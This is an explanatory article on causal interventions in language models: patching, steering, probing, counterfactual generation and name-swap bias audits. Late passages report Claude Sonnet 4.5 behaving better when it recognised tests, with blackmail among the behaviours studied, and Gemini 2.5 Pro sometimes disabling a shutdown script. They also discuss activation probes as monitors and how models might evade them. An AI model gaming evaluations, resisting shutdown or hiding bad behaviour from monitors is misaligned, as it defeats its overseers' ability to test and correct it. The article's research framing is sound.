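# Interventions on AI models: changing inputs, internal states and outputs to understand and control behaviour

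## What counts as an intervention on a model

An intervention on an AI model is a deliberate change to something the model computes with, such as a word in the prompt, the output of one layer, a sentence of its written reasoning, or the score of a possible answer. The experimenter makes the change from outside, lets the rest of the computation run normally, and compares the result with an unmodified run. Researchers do this to find out what a behaviour depends on or to change the behaviour. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, a review aimed mainly at statisticians, Dobriban (2025) ranks interventions among the most widely used tools in research on interpretability (how a model works inside), robustness (whether it holds up when inputs vary) and fairness.

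Most of this work concerns language models, and each method acts on a particular step between the prompt and the reply, so this section begins with those steps.

### From prompt to reply

A language model starts by splitting its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. This example comes from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a browser tool that lets people outside the field run interventions. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its layers update these vectors in sequence.

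Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running vector at a token position the residual stream, and it is the channel through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. In Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a layer comes down to two additions. With h for the residual stream at one position, and leaving out some rescaling steps:

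h_mid = h_old + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

h_new = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

An attention head moves information between positions. For the current position, it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, but no later ones. It then multiplies each of these positions' vectors by a learned matrix and takes the weighted sum of the results. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons' activations. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

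After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities: p(w) = exp(o_w) / Σ exp(o_v), where o_w is the logit of token w and the sum runs over all tokens v. Suppose only two tokens mattered, "Rome" with a logit of 9 and "Paris" with 7. Their probabilities would be about 88 and 12 per cent. Logits of 19 and 17 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

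The software then samples the next token at random according to these probabilities, or always takes the most probable one. It appends the token to the input and runs the model again. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs, and each run uses only the weights and the text so far.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the final logits are, apart from rescaling, a sum of contributions from the input token, each attention head and each MLP layer. An experimenter can therefore remove one head by taking its term out of the sum. Later components then receive a different stream and may produce different outputs, so the total effect can be larger or smaller than the missing term.

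This picture still fits recent models. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, Raschka finds that models such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are structurally close to GPT-2 from 2019, with changes to how they encode position, how they share work among attention heads and which nonlinear function they use. The change in nonlinear function affects what counts as a "neuron". Newer MLP layers multiply two intermediate vectors together before applying the final matrix, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, defines a neuron as one coordinate of that product. Comparing neuron results across papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines a neuron.

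### Notation, and the do-operator

The notation follows Dobriban. The input is x. The intermediates are e(x), which may stand for a single neuron, the residual stream at some layer, or the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The output scores, given as logits or probabilities, are o(x), and the final text is y.

Only the sampling step is random, and it makes y vary. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the network itself is deterministic, so a given input and edit always produce the same activations and scores. One run is therefore enough to measure how an activation edit changes the next token's scores for one prompt, but measuring an effect on whole replies takes many samples. Reasoning text is an intermediate, but it is sampled, so it varies too.

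Researchers write down interventions using the do-operator, borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2013) introduces it with a barometer in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a 1994 conference paper put online in 2013. A low barometer reading is evidence of a storm. If someone squeezes the barometer until it shows the same low reading, the reading is no longer evidence about the weather. Ordinary probability has one expression for both cases, the probability of a storm given the reading. Pearl adds a second, P(y | do(X = x)), for the probability of y when someone deliberately holds X at the value x.

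The operator has an exact meaning when each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes. Writing do(X = x) means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation alone. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as surgery on the model. X then no longer depends on whatever used to determine it, and the change can affect only the quantities computed from X, directly or through other variables.

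A neural network is already a list of such equations, so the notation carries over easily. Ferrando and colleagues write the output on input x, with one component's value replaced, as f(x | do(f^c(x) = h̃)), where f^c(x) is the output of component c and h̃ is the new value. In the symbols above, this is o(x | do(e = e′)), and the quantity of interest is its difference from o(x). In a transformer, the rule about reach means that an edit to the residual stream after layer 10 at the fifth token can affect later layers at that token and at the tokens after it. It can't affect the first four tokens, or anything in the first ten layers during the same run.

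### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input, one intermediate and one output score:

e = 3x

o = 2e + x

The input x affects the output o both directly and through e. Transformers also have both kinds of route, because the residual stream carries information past any single component. When x = 1, e = 3 and o = 7.

Suppose a log of ordinary runs contains one with e = 6. Only x = 2 produces that value, so the output in that run was 2 × 6 + 2 = 14. If we instead keep x at 1 and set e to 6 by hand, the first equation no longer applies but the second still does, so the output is 2 × 6 + 1 = 13.

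The outputs differ even though e is 6 in both cases, because x also contributes directly to o. We can infer something about x from observing e = 6, but not from setting e to 6, which leaves x unchanged. Pearl gives a condition under which observing and setting agree, which here requires that x have no connection to o except through e. Without the "+ x" in the second equation, both operations would give 12.

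More observation wouldn't reveal the effect of e on o. Someone who had only the logs would find that o rises by 7/3 for each unit of e, although the effect of e itself is 2. The other 1/3 comes from x, because o = 2e + x and x is always e/3. The same logs also fit o = 7x perfectly, and in that equation e has no effect. Only a run in which e differs from 3x can distinguish the two equations, and no ordinary input produces one.

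A drawback of the method is that edits can create off-distribution states, which ordinary inputs do not produce, such as the combination x = 1, e = 6. The toy network handles this state without trouble because its equations hold everywhere, but a trained network is not guaranteed to.

### Setting a value and shifting it

The edit in the example set e to a chosen number. An experimenter can also change e by adding to the value the model computes or by multiplying it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a hard intervention as one that replaces a variable's equation with a constant, and a soft intervention as one that replaces it with some other function. It uses the noun "interventional" for edits that modify the old equation. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, makes a similar distinction.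 It uses the notation do(v = v′) when the target v is set to a specific value, and a more general form for steering, scaling and fine-tuning, which do not fix a value.

Experiments that set a value differ mainly in where the new value comes from. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* uses four sources: zero, the neuron's average over a separate set of prompts, its value on some other prompt, and its value on a source prompt chosen for the purpose. The last is activation patching in the narrow sense, though Ferrando and colleagues use the name for all such replacements. They also list a fifth source, the component's value when the experimenter adds random noise to the input.

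The usual way to shift an activation is steering, which adds a fixed direction c to it: e′ = e(x) + λc, where the number λ sets the strength. Scaling instead multiplies the activation by a factor. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses both operations on a model that handles images and text. It steers by adding a direction to the residual stream at the output of a layer, and it scales by multiplying chosen neurons by a factor s, leaving all the others identical to the last bit. A factor between 0 and 1 weakens the neurons, a factor above 1 amplifies them, and s = 0 knocks them out by setting them to zero.

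In the toy network, three different edits look alike at x = 1 and come apart at x = 2:

| Edit to e | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 14 |
| Set to 6 | 13 | 14 |
| Add 3 | 13 | 20 |
| Multiply by 2 | 13 | 26 |
| Set to 0 | 1 | 2 |

Setting e to 6 has no effect at x = 2, because e was already 6. Adding 3 to e raises the output by 6 on every input, and doubling e has a larger effect the larger e was. A result from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the same edit does on other prompts. A report of an experiment has to state the operation as well as the component.

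Setting also destroys information that shifting preserves. After do(e = 6), e no longer carries any information about x, whereas after adding 3, e still rises and falls with x. Setting is therefore the natural way to test whether a component carries something the output depends on, while shifting suits pushing a behaviour in one direction and keeping the rest of the model's work intact.

Whether an intervention sets a value or modifies the old one depends on what one takes the variable to be. An experimenter can replace only the part of an activation h that lies along a unit vector u with the matching part of h′, the activation from another run: h̃ = h − (h·u)u + (h′·u)u. This modifies the old value of h if the variable is the whole vector, but sets the value outright if the variable is the single quantity h·u. Geiger and colleagues introduced their third category for cases like this one,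 because the concepts that researchers look for are often spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in several concepts.

### Where one can act

The most obvious intervention is to change the input, which anyone who can send a prompt can do. For example, an experimenter can replace "The Colosseum" with "The Eiffel Tower" in the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" and see whether the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

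An activation edit changes the model's internal state. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate their tool with the same two landmarks. A user copies the model's internal state at layer 20 on the token "Tower" into the same layer of the Colosseum run, and the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris" although the prompt still names the Colosseum. In code, such an edit is usually a hook, a small function that runs when the computation reaches a given layer and returns altered numbers. The experimenter has to choose the layer, the token positions and the timing. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* restricts every edit to the last token of the prompt. The software behind *FearCaut-Qwen* can apply an edit while the model processes the prompt, while it generates the reply, or during both stages. The main experiments apply edits during both.

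The third place to intervene is the reasoning text, or chain of thought. An experimenter can delete a step, insert an error or swap in another model's reasoning, then let the model continue. The fourth is the output. An experimenter can lower the logit of "Rome" before sampling, or replace the sampled token, and the model continues from the altered text. An experimenter can also edit the weights, the learned numbers in the model's matrices, and the edit applies to every later input.

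Published lists classify interventions differently. Dobriban's review starts with changes to inputs and extends the idea to intermediates, including chain-of-thought tokens. It covers methods that alter outputs, such as deleting doubtful claims from an answer, in a separate section on improving a system's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues list inputs, activations, representations and parameters (weights). They define representations as activations that have been transformed further, often by a learned transformation, which is meant to make their structure easier to see. They don't list reasoning text separately. The two schemes are compatible, because a reasoning step is an intermediate in producing the whole reply but part of the input when the model computes the next token.

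The interventions an experimenter can make depend largely on their access to the model. Dobriban distinguishes black-box access, where one sends inputs and receives outputs, from gray-box access, where the provider may also return probabilities. To work on activations, an experimenter needs to run the model on a machine they control or use a service that runs the edits on request. Outsiders rarely have either option for the strongest commercial models, so activation studies mostly use open-weight models, and independent tests of commercial products mostly change the prompt.

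### What falls outside, and the borderline cases

Joshi and colleagues identify an intervention by asking whether the experimenter manipulated the system or only observed it. A change counts only if it comes from the experimenter and not from the model's normal operation.

Reading activations does not count as an intervention under this test, however elaborate the method. This excludes probing, where a researcher trains a small classifier to detect a concept in the activations, and the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an earlier layer to show which tokens that layer's state is closest to. The distinction matters because a reading can describe a state fairly and still be a poor guide to its effect in another run. In the landmark example, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the state at "Tower", yet the patched run answered "Paris".

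Sorting past inputs is not an intervention either. A company might go through its chat logs and find that polite prompts got longer answers. But the users, rather than the company, chose the wording, and polite users may ask different questions, which could explain the longer answers.

Asking a model about its earlier answer does not count as an intervention on the computation that produced it. The question "Why did you say Rome?" starts a new computation on a longer input and leaves the one that produced "Rome" unchanged. The reply is another output that needs explaining.

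Gradients are harder to classify. A gradient measures how fast the output would change with a tiny change to some quantity, and software can compute it without editing anything. Joshi and colleagues class gradient-based explanations as observational. But in the toy network, the gradient of o with respect to e, with x held fixed, is 2, and it exactly predicts the effect of any edit to e. Real networks are nonlinear, so their gradients only approximate the effect of an edit and can be wrong for large edits. Ferrando and colleagues describe methods that use gradients to estimate, with little computation, what patching each component would do, and they cite work that found settings in which the estimate misses real effects. It seems fairest to treat a gradient as a prediction of an intervention's effect, which a few actual edits can then check.

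The most common borderline case is a reworded prompt. A user dislikes an answer, rephrases the question and gets a better one. In Pearl's notation this is do(x = x′), an intervention, because the user chose the new input. But the experiment is incomplete, because it doesn't show what made the answer better. If the user never ran the original wording under the same settings, they have nothing to compare with. If they ran it only once, the difference may come from sampling, and running the old wording again might have improved the answer just as much. The rephrasing has probably also changed several things at once, such as length, tone and the amount of detail, so even a reliable difference would have no clear cause.

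## How changing a model differs from observing it, and why the method spread

In records of a model's ordinary use, inputs differ in many ways at once, as a prompt and its reworded version do on a smaller scale. The model's outputs may therefore differ between two groups for reasons unrelated to what defines the groups, or show no difference even when the defining trait does affect them. Two hypothetical hiring models illustrate both cases.

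### Two hiring models

Suppose a company uses a language model to decide which applicants to interview. Applicants belong to group A or group B, and their names reveal which. Each applicant either has relevant experience or has none. The model's decisions depend only on the name and the experience.

One version of the model ignores names. It interviews 70% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones. In group A 80% of applicants have experience, and in group B 40% do, so the company's records show these interview rates:

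A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

B: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

The gap is 20 points. But if the company changes only the name on each application to one from the other group and resubmits it, both rates stay the same, because the whole gap comes from experience.

Another version favours names from group A. It interviews 70% of experienced and 20% of inexperienced applicants with A names, but only 60% and 10% of those with B names. This time 40% of group A have experience and 60% of group B do:

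A: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

B: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

The records show no gap because group B's greater experience cancels the penalty on its names. Swapping the names reveals the penalty because group A's rate falls to 30% and group B's rises to 50%.

| | Ignores names: A | Ignores names: B | Favours A names: A | Favours A names: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with experience | 80% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
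| Interview rate in the records | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Rate after swapping names | 60% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

The company could also have found the penalty in its records by comparing applicants with the same experience, 70% against 60% at one level and 20% against 10% at the other. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the general formula, Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), which averages the outcome rates using the same mix of z (here, experience) for both values of x (here, the group the name signals). The formula is valid if z is the only thing that affects both x and y, and Pearl points out that the data can't test that assumption in this three-variable case. Real applications also differ in schools, employers, career gaps and phrasing, and an analyst can't be sure the records include everything relevant. Swapping only the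 name holds all these differences constant without anyone having to list them, which is why real hiring audits of language models rely on swaps.

A swap doesn't show whether a gap due to experience is fair. The version that ignores names still interviews group A at one and a half times the rate of group B. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the job needs the experience and on why fewer people in group B have it. The company could also intervene by adding experience to applications that lack it, which would raise the interview rate by 50 percentage points. That increase measures how much weight the model gives to experience, but the company would still have to decide whether that weight is justified.

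### Three levels of causal claim

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest, association, concerns what seeing one thing indicates about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second, intervention, concerns the result of a deliberate change, such as doubling a price. Sales records alone can't establish that result, because earlier price rises may have happened under different conditions. The third, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a headache that stopped after someone took an aspirin would have stopped anyway. Pearl writes this as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

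Evidence from one level is not, in general, enough to answer questions at a higher level. This result is known as the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, and *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) restates it formally. In the toy network from the previous section, for example, two equations fitted the logs but predicted different effects for the same edit.

The step from intervention to counterfactual is easier to miss. Suppose a model selects a given applicant for interview half the time, whichever name is on the application. The name may never make a difference, or it may always make one, with every random draw that produces an interview under one name producing a rejection under the other. The interview rate is 50% for both names in either case, so comparing rates can't show which is true.

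Joshi and colleagues explain which claims about a model's internals each level can support. In one of their examples, a simple classifier predicts a text's sentiment (positive or negative) from layer 12 with 92% accuracy. This supports the claim that sentiment can be decoded from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment or that the model uses what the classifier found.

To reach the second level, a researcher could shift the layer's activations along the classifier's direction and find that the model's verdicts on film reviews become more favourable. This would show that the edit changes the verdicts, on average, for the prompts tested. Editing other layers might have the same effect, and the result might not hold for restaurant reviews. A third-level claim would be that the model called a particular review positive, but would have called it negative if layer 12 had held certain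 other values. That claim might not hold for other reviews.

Published claims often go further than this. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read more strongly than the evidence supported. They assigned common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to a level, so the figure measures loose wording rather than the number of wrong findings.

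### Why a readable concept may go unused

The sentiment classifier is a probe. In its simplest form it computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. The training that sets w doesn't take into account how the model uses h, and the model's later layers may use entirely different directions in h.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and both are +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, but the later layers use only h₁. A probe on h₂ will classify every text correctly, yet setting h₂ to zero will not change the output. Residual streams can easily contain unused values like h₂, because information stays there until a later layer overwrites it.

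A probe can also score well when the activations don't contain the concept at all. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes an experiment with such activations. When the concept was uncorrelated with the feature the model did use, the probe scored about 50%, no better than chance. As the correlation in the data rose, so did the probe's accuracy, because the probe was detecting the other feature.

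In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues compared how well probes detect a property with how much the model's predictions worsen when that property is removed. They studied BERT, an early Google transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. For each of six grammatical or semantic properties, they trained a linear probe on the activations just before word prediction, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the remaining activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT identified about 94% of words, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

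| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Always guessing the commonest label (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
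| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries far better than chance, but removing the phrase-boundary information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. (Joshi and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that removing part-of-speech information had minimal effect, but the results contradict this.) Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing the property hurt performance was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a probe can detect a property the model does not use.

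The control matters most for grammatical relations. Removing them took out 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and random removal on that scale did nearly as much damage, so most of the damage reflects the size of the edit. BERT does seem to make slight use of phrase boundaries, though, when it guesses hidden words, the task it was trained on. Removing the boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point.

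Later work improved the removal step. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a way to erase all linearly readable information about a concept at once, without removing hundreds of dimensions. When this method was used to erase part of speech from BERT, it did the most damage at layer 11, although probes read part of speech best in earlier layers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the comparison between random and targeted removal on three tasks. Random removal did more harm than targeted removal on two of them with the original method, but on none with the newer methods. The exact figures from 2020 are therefore less reliable than the general finding.

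More recent steering experiments support the same conclusion. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the direction that best detects a concept differed from the one that best changes it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers lowered their median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The same restriction improved steering by a median of 17% in a Llama model and 118% in a Gemma model. Ordinary probes evidently rely in part on directions that have little effect on later layers.

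A model can also rely on a feature to a greater or lesser degree. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied features of GPT-2 small that each respond strongly to one name, in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Deleting one feature reduced the model's preference for the matching name by about 0.7 logits, so the feature did contribute. But the model was still correct on 98% of prompts when fifteen of them were deleted together, and the most selective features tended to have the weakest effects.

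### What rerunning a network can verify

A neural network seems to be the one subject for which counterfactual claims are easy to verify. Pearl places counterfactuals beyond ordinary experiments because researchers cannot go back to patients who took a drug and see how they would have done without it. With a network, an experimenter can run the same input again, with the same weights and one edit, and see what the network would have done. It therefore sounds odd that Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about models "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

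This is exact for a single step, but for sampled text the experimenter also has to hold the randomness fixed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) does this by treating sampling as adding a random number to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. In the earlier example, "Rome" had a logit of 9 and "Paris" 7. If their random numbers are 0.2 and 1.5, the totals are 9.2 and 8.5, and the model answers "Rome". If an edit lowers the logit of "Rome" to 8, the same random numbers give totals of 8.2 and 8.5, so on this occasion the model would have answered "Paris". With fresh random numbers, the experimenter could learn only that the probability of "Rome" falls from 88% to 73%.

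Other sampling schemes give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, so the answer depends on the scheme assumed. If the random numbers behind a given text are unknown, the method draws a set that could have produced it. Ravfogel and colleagues applied this method to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B and found that edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated continuations.

That finding is relevant to the problem Joshi and colleagues describe. Rerunning a network with certain numbers changed shows what it would do with those numbers, but people usually want to know things like what the model would have answered had it taken the landmark to be in Rome, with everything else unchanged. Copying an activation from a prompt about the Colosseum changes the city, but it may also change the country, the age of the building and whatever else the vector holds. The output depends on the whole vector,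 so it doesn't reveal which of these concepts was responsible.

To separate concepts, researchers need examples in which one concept varies while the others stay fixed, which is roughly what "controlled supervision" means. Joshi and colleagues give the example of data in which sentiment and topic always change together. No analysis of such data can isolate a direction for sentiment alone, however many times researchers rerun the model. The two positions are therefore compatible. Researchers can verify what a model would do if its activations were different by rerunning it with edited activations, but to draw the same conclusion about a human concept, they also need evidence that the edit changed that concept and little else.

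Changing an input raises the same issue. Resubmitting an application under a new name shows exactly how the model responds to that name. But a name can suggest age, class and religion as well as the group under study, so the experimenter still has to establish what the swap changed.

### Why researchers took it up

Interventions on people and economies are slow, expensive and often unethical. Most of these obstacles disappear with a neural network. An experimenter who has the weights can set any variable in the computation, including ones that no natural input would change without also changing others. Even an experimenter who can only send prompts has more control than most social scientists.

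Repeating an intervention also takes little computation, at least on small models. Munigety identified the attention heads behind GPT-2 small's name completions in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor, and all the reported experiments took about twenty minutes. Larger models and more components to test require more resources. So does having people judge the outputs, which Joshi and colleagues count as a reason researchers often fall back on methods that need no intervention.

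An edit that shows what causes a behaviour can also be used to control it. Google DeepMind's December 2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This was evidence that recognising the tests had been suppressing bad behaviour, and the edit also gave Anthropic a way to run the tests with less of that interference. The evidence is not conclusive, because side effects of an edit are hard to rule out, and several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without bringing out blackmail, one of the behaviours under study.

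The method has several origins. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in word embeddings, the fixed vectors that language systems then used for words, and removed it from words such as "programmer" that should be neutral. The removals in amnesic probing use the same basic operation. In 2018 two research groups published tests that swap "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations and check whether a system still links the pronoun to the same person.

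Work on the inside of networks moved more slowly. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) report that the field relied on visualisations and other correlational methods for most of the 2010s, and then on probes as transformers became dominant. They date the first signs of the current approach to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began forcing individual neurons on or off and using a probe's gradients to alter activations. In 2020 Vig and colleagues joined the two lines of work by applying mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting an effect into the routes it takes, to gender bias in GPT-2. They scored neurons and attention heads by how much of the bias passed through them. (The section on tracing effects through activations gives the formulas.) By 2023 researchers were steering whole replies with a single vector. Researchers in fairness,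 robustness and interpretability now share much of this vocabulary, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey causal methods for language models across all three areas in *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration*.

### When prediction is enough

Many uses of a model's internals need no causal claim. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that read Gemini's activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes only need to flag harmful requests correctly, whether or not Gemini itself uses the directions they read. Gemini already computes the activations when it processes a request, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the request. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8%, to a language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone. Google has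 put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini.

Such monitors rely on correlations that can fail when the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. New probe designs largely fixed this but helped little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves open whether its probes transfer to other deployed systems. It also raises the possibility of using probe scores as a training signal. The causal question is then whether rewarding low scores would make the model behave better or only change its internal states so that the probe no longer detects bad behaviour.

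Google DeepMind's essay argues more broadly that interpretability should be judged by success on well-chosen practical tasks, using the simplest method that works, and not by how fully researchers understand the mechanism. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, steering worked even though the researchers had a very incomplete picture of the model. Interventions remain central to this approach, but the essay disputes the need to add a complete causal account once they work. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the DeepMind team read its reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified in the prompt that shutdown did. The model then always complied.

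Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task is informative only if whatever produced it also holds outside that task, and that a causal analysis can indicate in advance when it won't. Google DeepMind accepts part of this, warning that a lie detector that catches only open admissions would pass a benchmark but miss strategic deception. It recommends continued testing on new distributions. Joshi and colleagues want that testing too, and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their framework can predict failures. Until someone does, the case for going beyond prediction is strongest where a monitor or an edit must work in conditions that nobody can test beforehand.

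## Building input pairs and measuring the difference

Measuring the effect of changing an input takes six steps. The experimenter states the quantity to estimate, chooses what to change, builds input pairs, chooses an outcome, runs both inputs in each pair, and compares the results. In the running example, a model rates job applications from 1 to 5, and the experimenter wants to know whether the applicant's name affects the rating.

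### Stating the quantity and choosing the change

In the notation used so far, the quantity is the average of o(x′) − o(x), where x is an application and x′ is the same application with a different name. The average depends on which applications are included, so the experimenter has to specify them.

The measured difference can also depend on the direction of the change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models, which score a language model's responses so that training can favour the better ones. It found that making helpful responses unhelpful can change the score by a very different amount from making unhelpful responses helpful.

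A model may also react differently to different ways of making the same change, such as swapping a patient's pronouns or editing a line that reads "gender: male". Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that "the effect of gender" then has no single value. An experiment estimates an average over the wordings it used, so "the effect of swapping these 40 names" is a safer description than "the effect of race".

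### Four ways to build the pairs

**Templates** are fixed texts with a slot for the name. They are easy to write and keep every other word constant, but the result may depend on the template. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) found, on four language tasks, that small edits to templates changed the measured bias and could shift it in different directions.

Using many templates reduces the error that comes from relying on one. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, scored eight models with 360 templates that varied the task, the model's assigned role, the perspective and the tone. They then compared the full score with smaller audits of 200 responses per model. Audits that used one template differed from the full score by 10.6 percentage points on average, while audits that spread the 200 responses randomly across the templates differed by 1.9.

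Filling the slots can also go wrong. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes a hiring audit in which one part, using reworded instructions, seemed to show a large penalty for Black names. The schedule had accidentally put those names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the applications with White names. Comparing the same applications made the penalty disappear. Counting how often each application appears with each group of names would reveal this mistake.

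**Hand-written minimal edits** suit cases where changing one word is enough to create the difference being tested. Dobriban describes a test that uses the prompt "The doctor called the nurse because he was late. Who was late?" The experimenter changes "he" to "she" and measures how much more probable the answer "nurse" becomes. The model might also link the two pronouns to different positions in the sentence, so an improved version repeats the test with "doctor" and "nurse" swapped. Such edits are slow to write, and a small set reflects its author's choices. A second reader can check each pair for differences the author missed.

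**Rewrites by a language model** can change qualities such as tone, which depend on more than a single word. But they often change other things too, such as length, grammar and typing errors. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for positive sentiment and 0.3 for having no typing errors. A negative review with typing errors scores 1.0. The rewriter makes it positive and also corrects the errors, so the score rises to 1.8, and sentiment appears to add 0.8 points instead of 0.5.

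Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. The rewriter turns the positive version back into a negative one, which keeps the clean spelling and scores 1.3. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5, the right answer. The method assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score separately from sentiment. The second rewrite also helps detect the problem, because if the scores don't return to their original distribution, something besides sentiment has changed.

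A language model told to change only one thing in a text may still change other things. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used a language model to insert flaws into papers. Human annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness as intended, but only 79.4% were minimal. Asking for small edits can also make them less likely to have the intended effect. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models for edits that would change their own predictions. On a dataset about income, about 97% of the edits worked when they could be any size, compared with 36% when they had to be minimal.

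Automatic checks can catch some bad rewrites. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) accepts an edit only if it replaces one value with another and leaves the surrounding text intact, which rules out changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends". *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) generated 5,673 variants of 100 school mathematics problems and kept the 78.9% that passed checks on numbers and meaning. Golsefid also measured how much of the text each edit had changed, since a generator asked for a heavy rewrite may produce a light one. Many of these checks rely on a language model, so a person should still read a sample.

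**Deleting or adding noise to tokens** tests whether the model needs a piece of information. An experimenter can delete the name, or add random numbers to the vectors that represent it. Deletion shortens the text and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. Noise keeps the length but can create an off-distribution state, so the model may react to the unusual input rather than to the missing name. As checks, the experimenter can delete or add noise to an irrelevant word of similar length, and try several noise levels.

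### What each outcome can hide

The same effect can look large or small depending on how the experimenter records it. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and an edit lowers the logit difference between "yes" and "no" by 0.5 on every prompt:

| Logit difference | Probability of "yes" | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 → 3.5 | 98.2% → 97.1% | yes → yes |
| 0.3 → −0.2 | 57.4% → 45.0% | yes → no |
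| −4.0 → −4.5 | 1.8% → 1.1% | no → no |

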